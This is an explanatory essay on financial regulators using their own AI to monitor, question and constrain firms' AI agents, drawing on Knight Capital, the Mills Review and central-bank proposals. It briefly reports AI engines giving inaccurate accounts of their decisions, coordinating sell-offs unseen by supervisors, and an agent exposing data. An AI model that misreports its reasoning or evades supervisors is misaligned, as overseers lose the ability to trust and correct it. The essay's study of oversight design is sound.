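# How a Regulator's AI Could Oversee Other AI Systems in Real Time

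## Supervision, AI agents and the cost of delay

Public authorities supervise banks, brokers, insurers and other firms whose failures can do great damage to people outside the firm. Most of this work moves at the pace of human staff. A firm sends in figures, an official reads them, and a letter or a meeting follows. Some firms have begun giving tasks to AI agents, software that can make payments or place orders without waiting for a person, and can do so many times before an official reads that day's reports. Several academics and regulators have therefore proposed that authorities use their own AI to monitor firms' agents, question them and perhaps stop them while they are still acting. The most developed proposals concern finance.

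### What a supervisor does

A supervisor keeps overseeing the same firms, whereas a legislature passes a law and moves on, and an auditor signs an opinion on a firm's books for a given year and leaves. The supervisor works in a repeating cycle. It sets rules, usually in more detail than the statute, and collects returns, the standard reports that firms must file. It asks about anything odd in them and, if the answers are bad enough, intervenes by ordering a change, restricting a line of business or imposing a penalty. It uses what it learns in the next round of rules and questions.

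GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* reduces supervision to information gathering and discretionary authority. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, evaluate a product before it goes on sale and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Discretion matters because a firm that knows exactly which numbers supervisors will check can arrange its business around them.

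Supervising large banks takes a lot of labour, according to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which looks to banking and nuclear power for lessons about AI developers. Large banks file daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors spend most of their time reading reports, but they also meet the bankers and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Mostly they check whether the bank manages its risks competently. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's summary is misleading.

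Authorities already do parts of this job with supervisory technology, or suptech, the tools they use to collect and analyse data on the firms they oversee. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), runs algorithms over reports of all transactions in US securities markets to look for manipulation. No human team could read that many reports. But the method needs highly standardised data, as the same essay points out, and it misses unexpected information that emerges in conversation. Language models could in principle also read unstructured material and ask follow-up questions.

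### AI agents and the supervisory channel

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools to achieve specific goals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail what is new. The user sets a goal, but the agent works out how to reach it and changes its approach as information arrives. It can use tools and recruit other AI systems, and it acts directly on outside systems, for example by starting a transaction. Unlike with its older payment software, a bank cannot write down in advance every step an agent will take.

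Mills reports that more than half of industry respondents are piloting or deploying agentic AI, which was effectively absent from related surveys two years earlier. Most deployments are still narrow, with a person overseeing them.

A supervisory channel is the technical and legal link through which an authority's AI observes, questions or constrains a firm's agent. Without a legal right to demand answers, the authority would receive only the data the firm chose to share. The channel can do four jobs. A bank might, for example, have an agent that pays suppliers' invoices for small businesses.

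- **Observing.** The authority takes a copy of the bank's payments from the company that operates the payment system. Its AI finds that the agent has paid one invoice eleven times.
- **Receiving reports.** Every hour the bank sends a message giving the number of payments the agent made, the number it held back and the number that customers disputed.
- **Asking questions.** The authority's AI sends a query that no standard report covers: why did the agent change a supplier's account details on Tuesday, and who approved the change?
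- **Constraining.** The authority sets a limit that the agent cannot pass, such as no payment above £10,000 to a new payee until someone at the bank has looked at it.

Observing and constraining need different powers and carry different risks, and it is possible to want one without the other. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) similarly distinguishes oversight from control, which acts beforehand or in real time. It also cites a 2017 study by Cullen and Brennan, who showed that company boards cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once. Boards are not regulators, but the finding is a reason for some caution about giving one authority's AI all four jobs.

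The difference between an observation and a report matters just as much. An observation is data that the authority obtains from a source the firm does not control, while a report is information that the firm or its agent provides. The payment operator's records will show that the money left, but the authority depends on the bank to learn why, and which payments the agent considered and dropped. Even if the bank streams its agent's log to the authority every second, the log is still a report, because the bank runs the system that writes it.

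### Why delay costs money

When an agent goes wrong, harm continues until something stops it. The time this takes has four parts: detection (someone or something notices), reporting (the news reaches whoever can decide), decision (they settle on a response) and action (the response takes effect). So, roughly:

loss ≈ rate of harm × (detection + reporting + decision + action)

The rate here is an average. Losses per minute will rise if the harm spreads, and the final loss will be smaller if the bank can recover payments.

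Suppose the invoice agent sends £1,000 a minute to the wrong accounts. The bank notices after 5 minutes, but the authority learns of it only from the next daily return, 24 hours later. Officials take an hour to decide what to do, and the bank needs 15 minutes to carry out their instruction. If the bank does nothing in the meantime, the payments continue for 1,520 minutes and the loss is £1.52 million. A live link that removes the reporting delay would cut the loss to £80,000. Faster data would then help little. Even instant detection would save only another £5,000, because most of the remaining loss occurs during the hour officials take to decide.

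The delay can also come from detection. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

An older case provides real numbers, although it involved no AI agent. Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a conventional automated program called SMARS, began flooding the market with orders. The SEC describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

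A few days earlier, a technician had copied new code onto seven of SMARS's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that switched it on. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

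From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million a minute. That average is a little artificial because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get out. It also excludes the effect on other investors. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

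Knight had nearly an hour and a half of warning before the market opened at 9:30, about twice as long as the failure itself lasted. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they came in, and nobody acted on them. Sending them faster would have changed nothing, because nobody had the job of responding.

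The rest of the delay came after the open. Senior staff could see a large position building in an account that Knight used for unmatched trades, but the account collected positions from several sources and they could not quickly tell where these were coming from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight's monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high, which made its figures wrong. The technology team then tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading, with no guidance on when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

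If Knight had disconnected the router after ten minutes, losing money at the average rate until then, it would have lost around $100 million. Knight knew how to automate such a shutdown, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

Working in the ordinary way, the SEC issued its order more than fourteen months after the event. A regulator's AI with live data from the exchanges could probably have spotted within minutes that one broker was dominating trade in dozens of stocks. But a message to Knight would have reached the same people, who would still have lacked instructions. To save much money, the regulator would have needed either a firm under a clear duty to disconnect or a way to cut off the orders itself, as exchanges can already halt trading in a stock. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, defines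 real-time failure detection to include a response as well as a warning, so the monitor flags an anomaly and then either halts the agent or escalates to a person.

Knight's paperwork also shows that a report can be wrong without anyone lying. The broker had to keep a written description of its risk controls, and an early version left out its Electronic Trading Group, a significant source of its orders. The chief executive's annual certificate never stated that the controls complied with the rule, because of a drafting error he did not notice. An AI would have learned very little about SMARS from those documents, however fast it read them.

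### The authority, the firm and its AI

The SEC based its case on a 2010 rule that requires brokers with market access to control the risks of that access. As in this case, the authority generally oversees the firm, which must control its own machines.

Economists describe supervision as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (the authority) tries to get an agent (the bank) to act in society's interest. In an article for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann think AI strains this arrangement. When the bank uses an AI system, it adds a further link, which they call "principal–agent-AI". The authority can threaten the bank with fines, and the bank can claw back a trader's bonus, but neither penalty works on an algorithm. Danielsson and Uthemann add that banks generally cannot explain how their AI reaches its decisions.

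The law has given firms little leeway on this point. When the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, it argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument. They agree that the regulated firm should remain primarily responsible for what its AI does, but they worry that a firm that buys in its AI may have too little of the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, while the firm knows only how it intends to use the model.

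Firms also have an incentive to monitor their AI lightly, because close monitoring produces evidence against them and light monitoring lets them plead ignorance. A live channel to the regulator could strengthen this incentive unless the regulator also requires every firm to do a minimum amount of monitoring. Reed and colleagues nonetheless conclude that oversight has to move into real time, with access to logs, clear escalation routes and possibly a power to suspend the AI, and that only automation makes this practical.

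There are three main proposals for overseeing AI agents in real time. Danielsson and Uthemann, who expect AI to compress financial crises into minutes or hours, want direct links between the authority's AI and firms' AI, along with automated facilities that could release liquidity in a crisis. Mills recommends that the FCA prepare for its own agents to exchange information with firms' agents and draft supervisory actions, while human supervisors make the key decisions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has published a framework called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which is not regulatory guidance. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution, and keeps records for later review.

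## The case for direct links between the authority's AI and firms' AI

Knight Capital lost its money because one of its servers ran the wrong code. Danielsson, a director of the Systemic Risk Centre, and Uthemann, a researcher at the Bank of Canada, worry more about a crisis in which every firm's software does what its owner wants. Their paper *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) distinguished microprudential regulation, which deals with day-to-day matters such as risk management and fraud, from macroprudential regulation, which tries to keep the whole system from failing. They expected AI to help with microprudential work, where data is plentiful and mistakes do little damage. They were much less hopeful about macroprudential work, because a typical developed country has a systemic crisis only one year in 43 and each crisis differs in its details.

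Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) later used a game-theoretic model to study AI in a crisis, and proposed remedies that included direct links between the authority's AI and firms' AI, automated lending, and an AI system for the authority itself. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) explains in the most detail how this would work.

### Why a crisis might take minutes

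According to Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bank tries to make money on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and to survive on the remaining one. When a shock arrives, the bank must decide whether to stay or run. Staying means holding its assets, or even buying what others are selling in a panic. Running means selling risky assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding before anyone else does. Moving first can greatly reduce losses. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

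A simplified calculation, much cruder than Danielsson and Uthemann's model, shows why banks run so readily. Let p be the bank's estimate of the chance that the shock becomes a crisis, L its extra loss if it stays and there is a crisis, and C its loss if it runs and there isn't one. It should run when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is £50 million and C is £5 million, the bank should run whenever p is above about 9%. So it can be sensible to run from a shock that will probably pass. When other banks start selling, p rises, which makes running more attractive to the banks that haven't sold. Economists call this a strategic complementarity.

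Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes all of this faster and more uniform, though it can happen without AI. A firm's AI engine, their term for the system that analyses markets and decides what to do, can work through prices, economic news and competitors' moves in seconds. Bank treasuries, which manage the cash a bank needs in a run, are already among the largest users of AI in banking, according to Danielsson.

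The engines can also follow one another without communicating. One engine sells, the price moves, and the others treat the movement as information and may sell too. If they keep learning from the market, they train each other. Danielsson calls this stigmergic coordination, after the way ants coordinate by leaving trails. It breaks no law, because nobody has agreed to anything, and supervisors may not be able to see it.

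Firms with similar AI are more likely to react to a shock in the same way. When firms see a shock differently, some buy what others sell and the market absorbs it. But many firms buy their AI from the same few vendors, who train it on overlapping data for much the same purpose. Even competing vendors may update their models at about the same time, according to a Systemic Risk Centre article.

Together, these effects could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. On ordinary days the same engines would smooth out small shocks, so markets would look calmer. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that central banks will conclude from their dashboards that AI stabilises markets.

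Periodic returns and committee meetings would then come too late. Existing safeguards might also weaken. For example, banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of outflows under stress, but the rule's assumptions about how fast money leaves may not hold once AI manages the cash.

Slow authorities could even cause the crisis. A bank's engine will take the expected official response into account, and it has more reason to run if it expects no timely help. In the calculation above, suppose the bank could count on prompt central-bank lending that cut L from £50 million to £10 million. It would then run only if p were above a third. This is the best part of the argument, and I think most economists would recognise it from ordinary bank runs. It also explains why the paper emphasises whether firms' AI regards the central bank as prepared.

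### What the authority would build

The authority first needs its own AI engine. Running an open model on its own computers gives it more control, but the model is probably less capable than a commercial one. A commercial model raises questions about confidential data and dependence on a foreign supplier. Danielsson and Uthemann suspect that most authorities cannot afford to build a leading engine and suggest that they hire a vendor in their own jurisdiction.

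The engine also needs data, which authorities often hold but cannot share. Before the 2008 crisis, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the data that did exist. The proposed solution is federated learning. Each authority trains a copy of the model on its own computers and records, then shares only the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A common model combines these weights. Danielsson and Uthemann say individual records are practically impossible to recover from the weights. That seems too confident, since researchers have in some settings recovered training examples from models and from the updates shared in federated training.

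Next comes the link to firms. It would use an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A typical exchange would go like this:

1. The authority's AI sends every bank's engine the same scenario and asks, in effect, "What would you do if this happened now?"
2. Each engine works out a response from the bank's actual positions, which stay inside the bank.
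3. The engine sends back its planned action, such as selling £300 million of bonds.
4. The authority's AI adds up the answers, estimates what they would do to prices, and asks again with the new prices.

The authority could use the same link to test a rule before adopting it. Suppose it wants to tighten the limit on leverage, the amount that banks borrow relative to their capital. It sends the draft to the engines and asks how they would rearrange their portfolios. If several would switch to derivatives that create the same leverage but fall outside the limit, the authority can close the gap before the rule takes effect. It could also send all the engines the same loan application and check their decisions against the lending rules.

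Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to have triggered facilities for crises, which would start some lending automatically when market indicators cross a published threshold. Central banks generally prefer to decide case by case whether to lend, and to keep markets uncertain about what they will do. With a triggered facility, the central bank would decide in advance what collateral to accept and how far below its market value to lend, which protects the bank from losses and makes the facility less attractive to abuse.

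A credible trigger for central bank intervention may deter the selling that would set it off. Danielsson explains in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that if the central bank credibly commits in advance to stepping in when prices fall by a given amount, firms' AI engines gain nothing by coordinating on strategies that pay off only if prices fall further. He accepts that a badly designed trigger would encourage firms to game it. For instance, a bank could take more risk because it expects a rescue, or push prices towards the threshold to get cheap funding.

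The proposal also includes a more ambitious "strategic" facility, in which the central bank's AI would watch for vulnerabilities, test possible interventions on firms' engines through the links, and carry out the best one. A person might be able to step in, but the AI would not have to wait for approval.

### The Bank of England's exercise

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest building on the Bank of England's (2024) system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise run by people. The Bank asked around 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, what they would do in a severe market shock. Ordinary stress tests usually look at one sector at a time, so they miss how one firm's attempts to protect itself can cause problems for others.

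The scenario lasted ten business days. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The Bank gave firms a daily narrative and paths for about 40 market variables. Firms worked out their losses and described how they would respond. The Bank then added up the answers, compared what firms expected of each other, and ran a second round with worse credit conditions.

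Non-bank firms faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a trade loses value. Most firms could meet the calls from assets they already held, but many then sold assets to rebuild their buffers. Sell orders for investment-grade sterling corporate bonds totalled roughly £7.5 billion: £4 billion from pension schemes and the funds that hedge their liabilities, £1.5 billion from insurers, and £1 billion each from open-ended funds and banks. Banks were willing to take only about £4 billion onto their books, and other buyers would arrive slowly. The Bank concluded that the market could suddenly become illiquid.

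Firms also misjudged each other. More than half of the fund managers thought they could raise cash urgently through additional repo (short-term borrowing against bonds). For over a third of those managers, every participating bank would have refused at least one of their funds.

The strongest argument for automating the exercise is how quickly its answers went out of date. The Bank used firms' positions from 31 October 2023 and published its final report in late November 2024. In between, hedge funds went from net lending in the gilt repo market to borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks then cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, more than doubling the sales in the exercise. With a live link, the Bank could have repeated its questions every week.

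The Bank of England intends to update its findings periodically, and in December 2025 it launched a second exercise, on private markets, according to its *System-wide exploratory scenario* page.

### Ten banks and a fall in bond prices

Suppose the authority's AI asks the engines of ten banks what they would do today if corporate bond prices fell by 5%. Seven would sell between £200 million and £600 million each, for a total of £3 billion. Two would do nothing and one would buy £200 million. The authority estimates from market data that other investors would buy £1 billion at that price.

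Each bank's plan looks reasonable on its own, because even the largest sale is well below the £1 billion that outside investors would take. Only the authority can see that the banks are all counting on the same buyers. Together, the plans would leave £1.8 billion of bonds without buyers, so prices would have to fall further.

The AI therefore repeats the query with a fall of 8%. The bank that planned to buy no longer buys, the two that planned to do nothing now sell £300 million each, and the original seven sell another £500 million in total. Finally, the AI sends the engines the 5% fall again, with the added condition that the central bank would lend against the bonds.

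| Scenario | Planned sales | Planned purchases | Bonds without a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall 5% | £3.0bn | £1.2bn | £1.8bn |
| Prices fall 8% | £4.1bn | £1.0bn | £3.1bn |
| Prices fall 5%, central bank lends | £0.9bn | £1.2bn | None |

With these invented numbers, the first price fall causes more selling, which a lending facility prevents. It is uncertain whether real markets behave like the second row. The Bank of England looked for such a loop in sterling corporate bonds and found no evidence that the expected price falls would cause significant additional sales.

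It is also unclear what the authority should do with the total. In a calm month it can tell the banks, who can then plan for fewer buyers, much as the Bank of England told firms where their expectations did not match. During a shock, the same message could start the run, since every bank would learn that the others are about to sell. If the authority asked about corporate bonds only when it was worried about them, even the question might reveal that worry. It would have to ask routinely about many markets, so that banks could infer little from any single question.

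### How well the premises hold up

Past crises are good evidence that firms with similar strategies sell together. Danielsson points to the crash of 19 October 1987, when programs that sold automatically as prices fell contributed to the decline, and to August 2007, when funds with the same strategies unwound them at the same time. In both cases, similar rules were enough to make firms sell together without modern AI. Pension schemes in the Bank of England's exercise likewise planned some sales under pre-agreed instructions, with little regard to price.

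The claim that AI will make crises more severe rests mainly on the game-theoretic model, which assumes that firms' AI behaves like a rational agent maximising an objective. Danielsson says he defines AI this way because it fits how economists think. The definition may well describe a program that optimises a bank's cash, but it less clearly describes a language model with a set of tools and a loosely worded goal.

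The jump from days to minutes is conjecture. Flash crashes show that trading can go wrong that fast, but a banking crisis also involves margin calls and strains at clearing houses. Danielsson's 2026 timetable allows hours to days for those. His claim that most institutions will run the same few models is also a forecast. Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund shares part of the worry in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*. He expects that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information. But he also thinks well-governed AI could make decisions more diverse, and he wants AI to augment supervisors' judgement without replacing it.

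A more practical objection is that an engine's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would actually do. The bank might have reasons to give a misleading answer, but honest answers can also be wrong. In the Bank of England's exercise, banks and other members of clearing houses predicted how much extra initial margin, a safety deposit on their trades, the clearing houses would demand. The median prediction was about nine times the clearing houses' own figure, largely because firms assumed the increase would resemble those in recent crises.

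If the authority asks a chatbot what the bank's treasury system would do in a given scenario, it gets a prediction from a different program. Danielsson himself warns that AI systems' explanations of their past decisions are often incorrect, and there is little reason to trust their descriptions of future ones more. It would be better to feed the scenario to a copy of the treasury system and record the orders it produces. This test would still leave out any manager who would overrule the system, and the moves by other firms that the system would see in a real crisis.

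The authority could check answers against what banks did in small shocks, using trading records from exchanges or clearing houses. This would catch an engine that is routinely wrong. It would be much less useful for judging answers about the one day in 1,000 when the bank stops pursuing profit and tries to survive. Firms would also adapt once they knew how the authority used their answers. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal is therefore subject to Goodhart's law, which they cite themselves. The law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities rely on it for control.

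If the authority's engine runs the same model as the banks' engines, it will miss the same risks, and Danielsson warns that officials may mistake the engines' agreement for evidence. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend using several engines from different vendors, trained on different data. That would help, but it would be expensive for authorities that already struggle to pay for one engine.

This is a particular problem for the strategic facility, which would have AI choose the intervention in the middle of a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI is least reliable then, because it has so few past crises to learn from, but they accept the risk because they think people would be too slow. A facility with a fixed trigger avoids much of the difficulty, since officials choose the threshold and the terms beforehand. It would not need a live link to firms' AI, although answers collected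 through one in calmer times could help officials set the threshold.

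## The case for AI agents that exchange information while humans decide

Danielsson and Uthemann's strategic facility would let a central bank's AI intervene without waiting for approval. Mills would give the FCA's AI much less authority. His review covers retail financial services, so he is mostly concerned with unsuitable loans, unfair prices, badly handled claims and fraud, and only occasionally with a crisis. In his sixth recommendation, he asks the FCA to consider an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would do much of the reading, checking and drafting, and could exchange information with firms' agents, but people would make the key decisions.

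### Five levels of autonomy

Mills borrows a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Each level takes its name from the human's role, which is easy to read backwards: the AI does most at the "observer" level. Applied to a lender's complaints return, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
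| 1. Operator | Summarises the return on request | Does everything else |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and checks the return with the supervisor | Shares the work |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the review and proposes questions | Gives guidance where the case needs judgement |
| 4. Approver | Prepares a formal request or a restriction | Authorises, changes or rejects it |
| 5. Observer | Issues the request or restriction within agreed limits | Monitors the results |

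Mills wants the FCA to develop its AI to the consultant and approver levels but not to the observer level. At the observer level, a person sets the limits and reviews the outcomes afterwards, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a decision, to audit it and to compensate anyone it harmed.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less clear than it looks in the table. An approver authorises "key steps", which leaves the other steps to the AI. Mills also makes human supervisors responsible for engagement with firms "outside agent-to-agent communication", yet he lists information requests among the things agents prepare for approval. Perhaps a routine query could go straight to a firm's agent while a formal demand would need a signature. Mills leaves this open, but the FCA would have to settle it because a firm may well treat any query from its regulator as an order.

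### What the agents would do

Mills thinks agents could support most of the supervisory cycle, from reading a firm's return to following up on its answers. Suppose a lender uses its own AI agent to deal with customers who have missed repayments:

1. **Sorting.** The lender's monthly file arrives with several hundred others. The FCA's agent moves it near the top because complaints have doubled.
2. **Testing.** The lender has told the FCA that its agent refers vulnerable customers to trained staff. The FCA's agent checks the file and finds that referrals fell from 11% of cases to 4% after a software update.
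3. **Asking.** The FCA's agent drafts a request for 200 case records from before and after the update. A supervisor approves it, and the lender's agent sends the records.
4. **Tracking.** The FCA's agent logs the problem and the date by which the lender has promised to fix it, then checks whether referrals recover.
5. **Proposing.** If they don't, the agent drafts an order to stop using the lender's agent for these customers. A supervisor decides whether to issue it.

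Everything the FCA learns here is reported by the lender, and the FCA observes nothing directly. The agents speed up the process, but they don't make the evidence more independent.

### Harms that no single firm can see

Mills also wants the FCA to watch for patterns across firms. His main example is a widely used AI model whose behaviour changes after an update. Each firm may notice only a change too small to act on, while customers across the market come to harm.

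Some invented numbers show why pooling the data helps. Suppose 40 insurers use the same model to assess claims. Each handles 1,000 claims a month, and about 20 of these normally lead to a complaint. After an update, the figure rises to 26. If complaints are independent of each other, the standard deviation of one insurer's monthly total is:

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

Six extra complaints in a month are about 1.4 standard deviations above normal for one insurer. A rise that large happens by chance in roughly one month in ten, so the insurer has little reason to investigate. Across all 40 insurers, complaints rise from 800 to 1,040. The standard deviation of the total is only 28, so the increase is 8.6 standard deviations, which chance can't plausibly explain.

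The FCA could do this only if it knew which insurers used the model. If it pooled them with 160 similar insurers that didn't, the same increase would be 3.8 standard deviations, which is still noticeable but wouldn't reveal the cause. Real complaints also aren't independent, since a winter storm can increase them at every insurer. The FCA would have to compare insurers that use the model with insurers that don't, and for that it needs a record of who buys AI from whom.

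The same approach could detect other problems. Mills suggests tools that search order and transaction data for market abuse, compare prices and complaints across firms, and scan promotions for misleading claims.

### Why people would keep the decisions

These market-wide patterns are a good reason to give the FCA more data and better AI, but they have little bearing on who should decide how to respond when the AI finds one. The case for having humans decide rests on accountability and judgement.

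An FCA restriction can close part of a firm's business, and if the firm challenges it, somebody at the FCA has to defend the reasons. An AI system cannot take that responsibility because, as Mills notes, it has no legal personality under UK law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. He also expects the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business, to continue to apply as firms automate. It would be awkward for the FCA to hold executives responsible for their firms' AI while nobody answered for the FCA's own. Mills says the FCA's use of AI should meet the standards it expects of firms.

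Judgement matters because many of the FCA's rules describe results and leave firms to decide how to achieve them. The Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. When the lender's referrals fall from 11% to 4%, vulnerable customers may be missing out on help, or the lender may have stopped referring people who didn't need it. A supervisor can talk to the lender's staff and judge whether they understand the problem.

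GovAI's argument for discretion also applies here. If software alone decided which returns were acceptable, a firm could test drafts on a similar model until one passed, which is harder to do when a human decides.

All this assumes that the approver actually makes the decision. Mills warns that human oversight at firms can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. The warning applies equally to the FCA. A supervisor who accepts 99% of drafts may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading them. The FCA could find out which by adding drafts with known errors and counting how many the supervisor catches.

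### Data, smaller firms and false alarms

Mills himself has doubts about whether the model is practical. Two agents can exchange records easily only if the records mean the same thing to both. One lender may count every angry phone call as a complaint, while another counts only letters and emails. Mills recommends a "deep dive" into the data and definitions to establish whether widespread communication between agents is feasible. He leaves open whether such communication needs machine-readable data throughout, or whether the FCA should proceed case by case.

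A case-by-case approach would be cautious and could start sooner. But the calculation for the 40 insurers needs comparable figures from all of them, so the FCA would lose much of the market-wide view. It would also need new protocols to establish each agent's identity and permissions. Mills separately sets out options for a common protocol for trusted agents.

Smaller firms may need simpler interfaces, more time or a different arrangement. So for some years, the FCA might see large firms' data every day but small firms' data only every quarter. A harm that started among small lenders could spread for months before it appeared in the FCA's data.

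Mills still worries that closer monitoring will discourage firms from taking reasonable risks unless the FCA sets its thresholds carefully. Suppose its AI checks 20 measures at each of 1,000 firms every month and raises an alert whenever one is more than two standard deviations above normal. Even if nothing is wrong, chance alone will produce about 450 alerts a month, assuming the measures follow a normal distribution. At half an hour each, they would take one supervisor six weeks to review. Firms would also have to answer the resulting queries, and might decide that a new product isn't worth the trouble. A threshold of three standard deviations would cut the false alarms to about 27 but would miss more real problems.

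### What the FCA has said it will do

Mills's recommendations do not bind the FCA. The FCA's page *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists them as matters for its board "to consider", and the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) that the board decides which to adopt and when. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, responded warmly but did not adopt them. He said in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase of AI-driven change* that they build on work the FCA was already doing, including its own use of AI.

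The FCA's work programme for 2026/27 comes closest to a commitment. According to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*, the FCA will use generative AI to review documents and support supervision, while people still make the decisions. It will also test automated data-sharing in a sandbox, a controlled setting for experiments.

The FCA's chief executive, Rathi, was more tentative in a speech on 24 June 2026, twelve days before the Mills Review came out. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) said the FCA was "exploring" agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. The agents would be used alongside supervisors' judgement to tackle market abuse faster. The Mills Review doesn't cover wholesale markets, so the FCA was evidently considering supervisory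 agents independently of it.

On 19 October the FCA moved beyond exploration and said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", as Law360 reported in *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It would automate more of its supervisory work, use AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene more quickly when it found possible problems. The same day, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, described agents and automation, including a "market first responder agent", for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026). She said this should free supervisors for complex work.

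Three days later, Rathi described agents that could review cases, combine returns and intelligence, and flag gaps for staff. His draft speech gave no timetable and left judgements about AI-driven manipulation and system-wide risk to human specialists, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

So the FCA is moving in the direction Mills recommended, automating more of its own work while people make the difficult decisions. But the tools that Rusu and Rathi described would work on reports and intelligence that the FCA already receives. On this evidence, the FCA has not yet acted on the most novel part of the recommendation, direct communication between its agents and firms' agents.

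### Whether approval restores the delay

The main objection to Mills's model is that it speeds up the exchange of information but still makes each intervention wait for a person's approval. The FCA's Rusu said in December 2025 that agentic AI brings new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace", as quoted in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). In its November 2026 guidance, the FCA is most concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale, according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Requiring a person to approve every intervention seems poorly suited to overseeing such agents.

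The faulty invoice agent loses £1,000 a minute, so the total loss depends heavily on whether officials are at work. With a live link the loss was £80,000, mostly from the hour that officials took to decide. If the authority's AI has an instruction ready and a supervisor approves it in ten minutes, the loss falls to £30,000. But if the fault begins at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody approves the instruction until 9 a.m. on Monday, the bank loses almost £1.9 million, including the 15 minutes it usually takes to act. This is more than it lost with a daily return and officials at work.

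The authority would therefore need approvers on duty at night and at weekends. Rathi mentioned continuous trading and weekend price-setting in his October speech, so the FCA can hardly assume that problems will arise only during office hours. At Knight Capital, even a ten-minute wait for approval would have been expensive.

Supporters of human approval can reply that most harms a supervisor handles unfold over days or months. Buy Now Pay Later, a form of short-term credit for shoppers, took about six years to come within the FCA's remit, although Rathi says the FCA intervened sooner. A day's wait for approval hardly matters for a harm on that timescale. The 40 insurers' updated model produces 240 extra complaints a month. If pooled data lets the FCA find the fault after one month instead of six, it prevents about 1,200 complaints, while waiting a day for a supervisor to approve the response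 allows about eight more.

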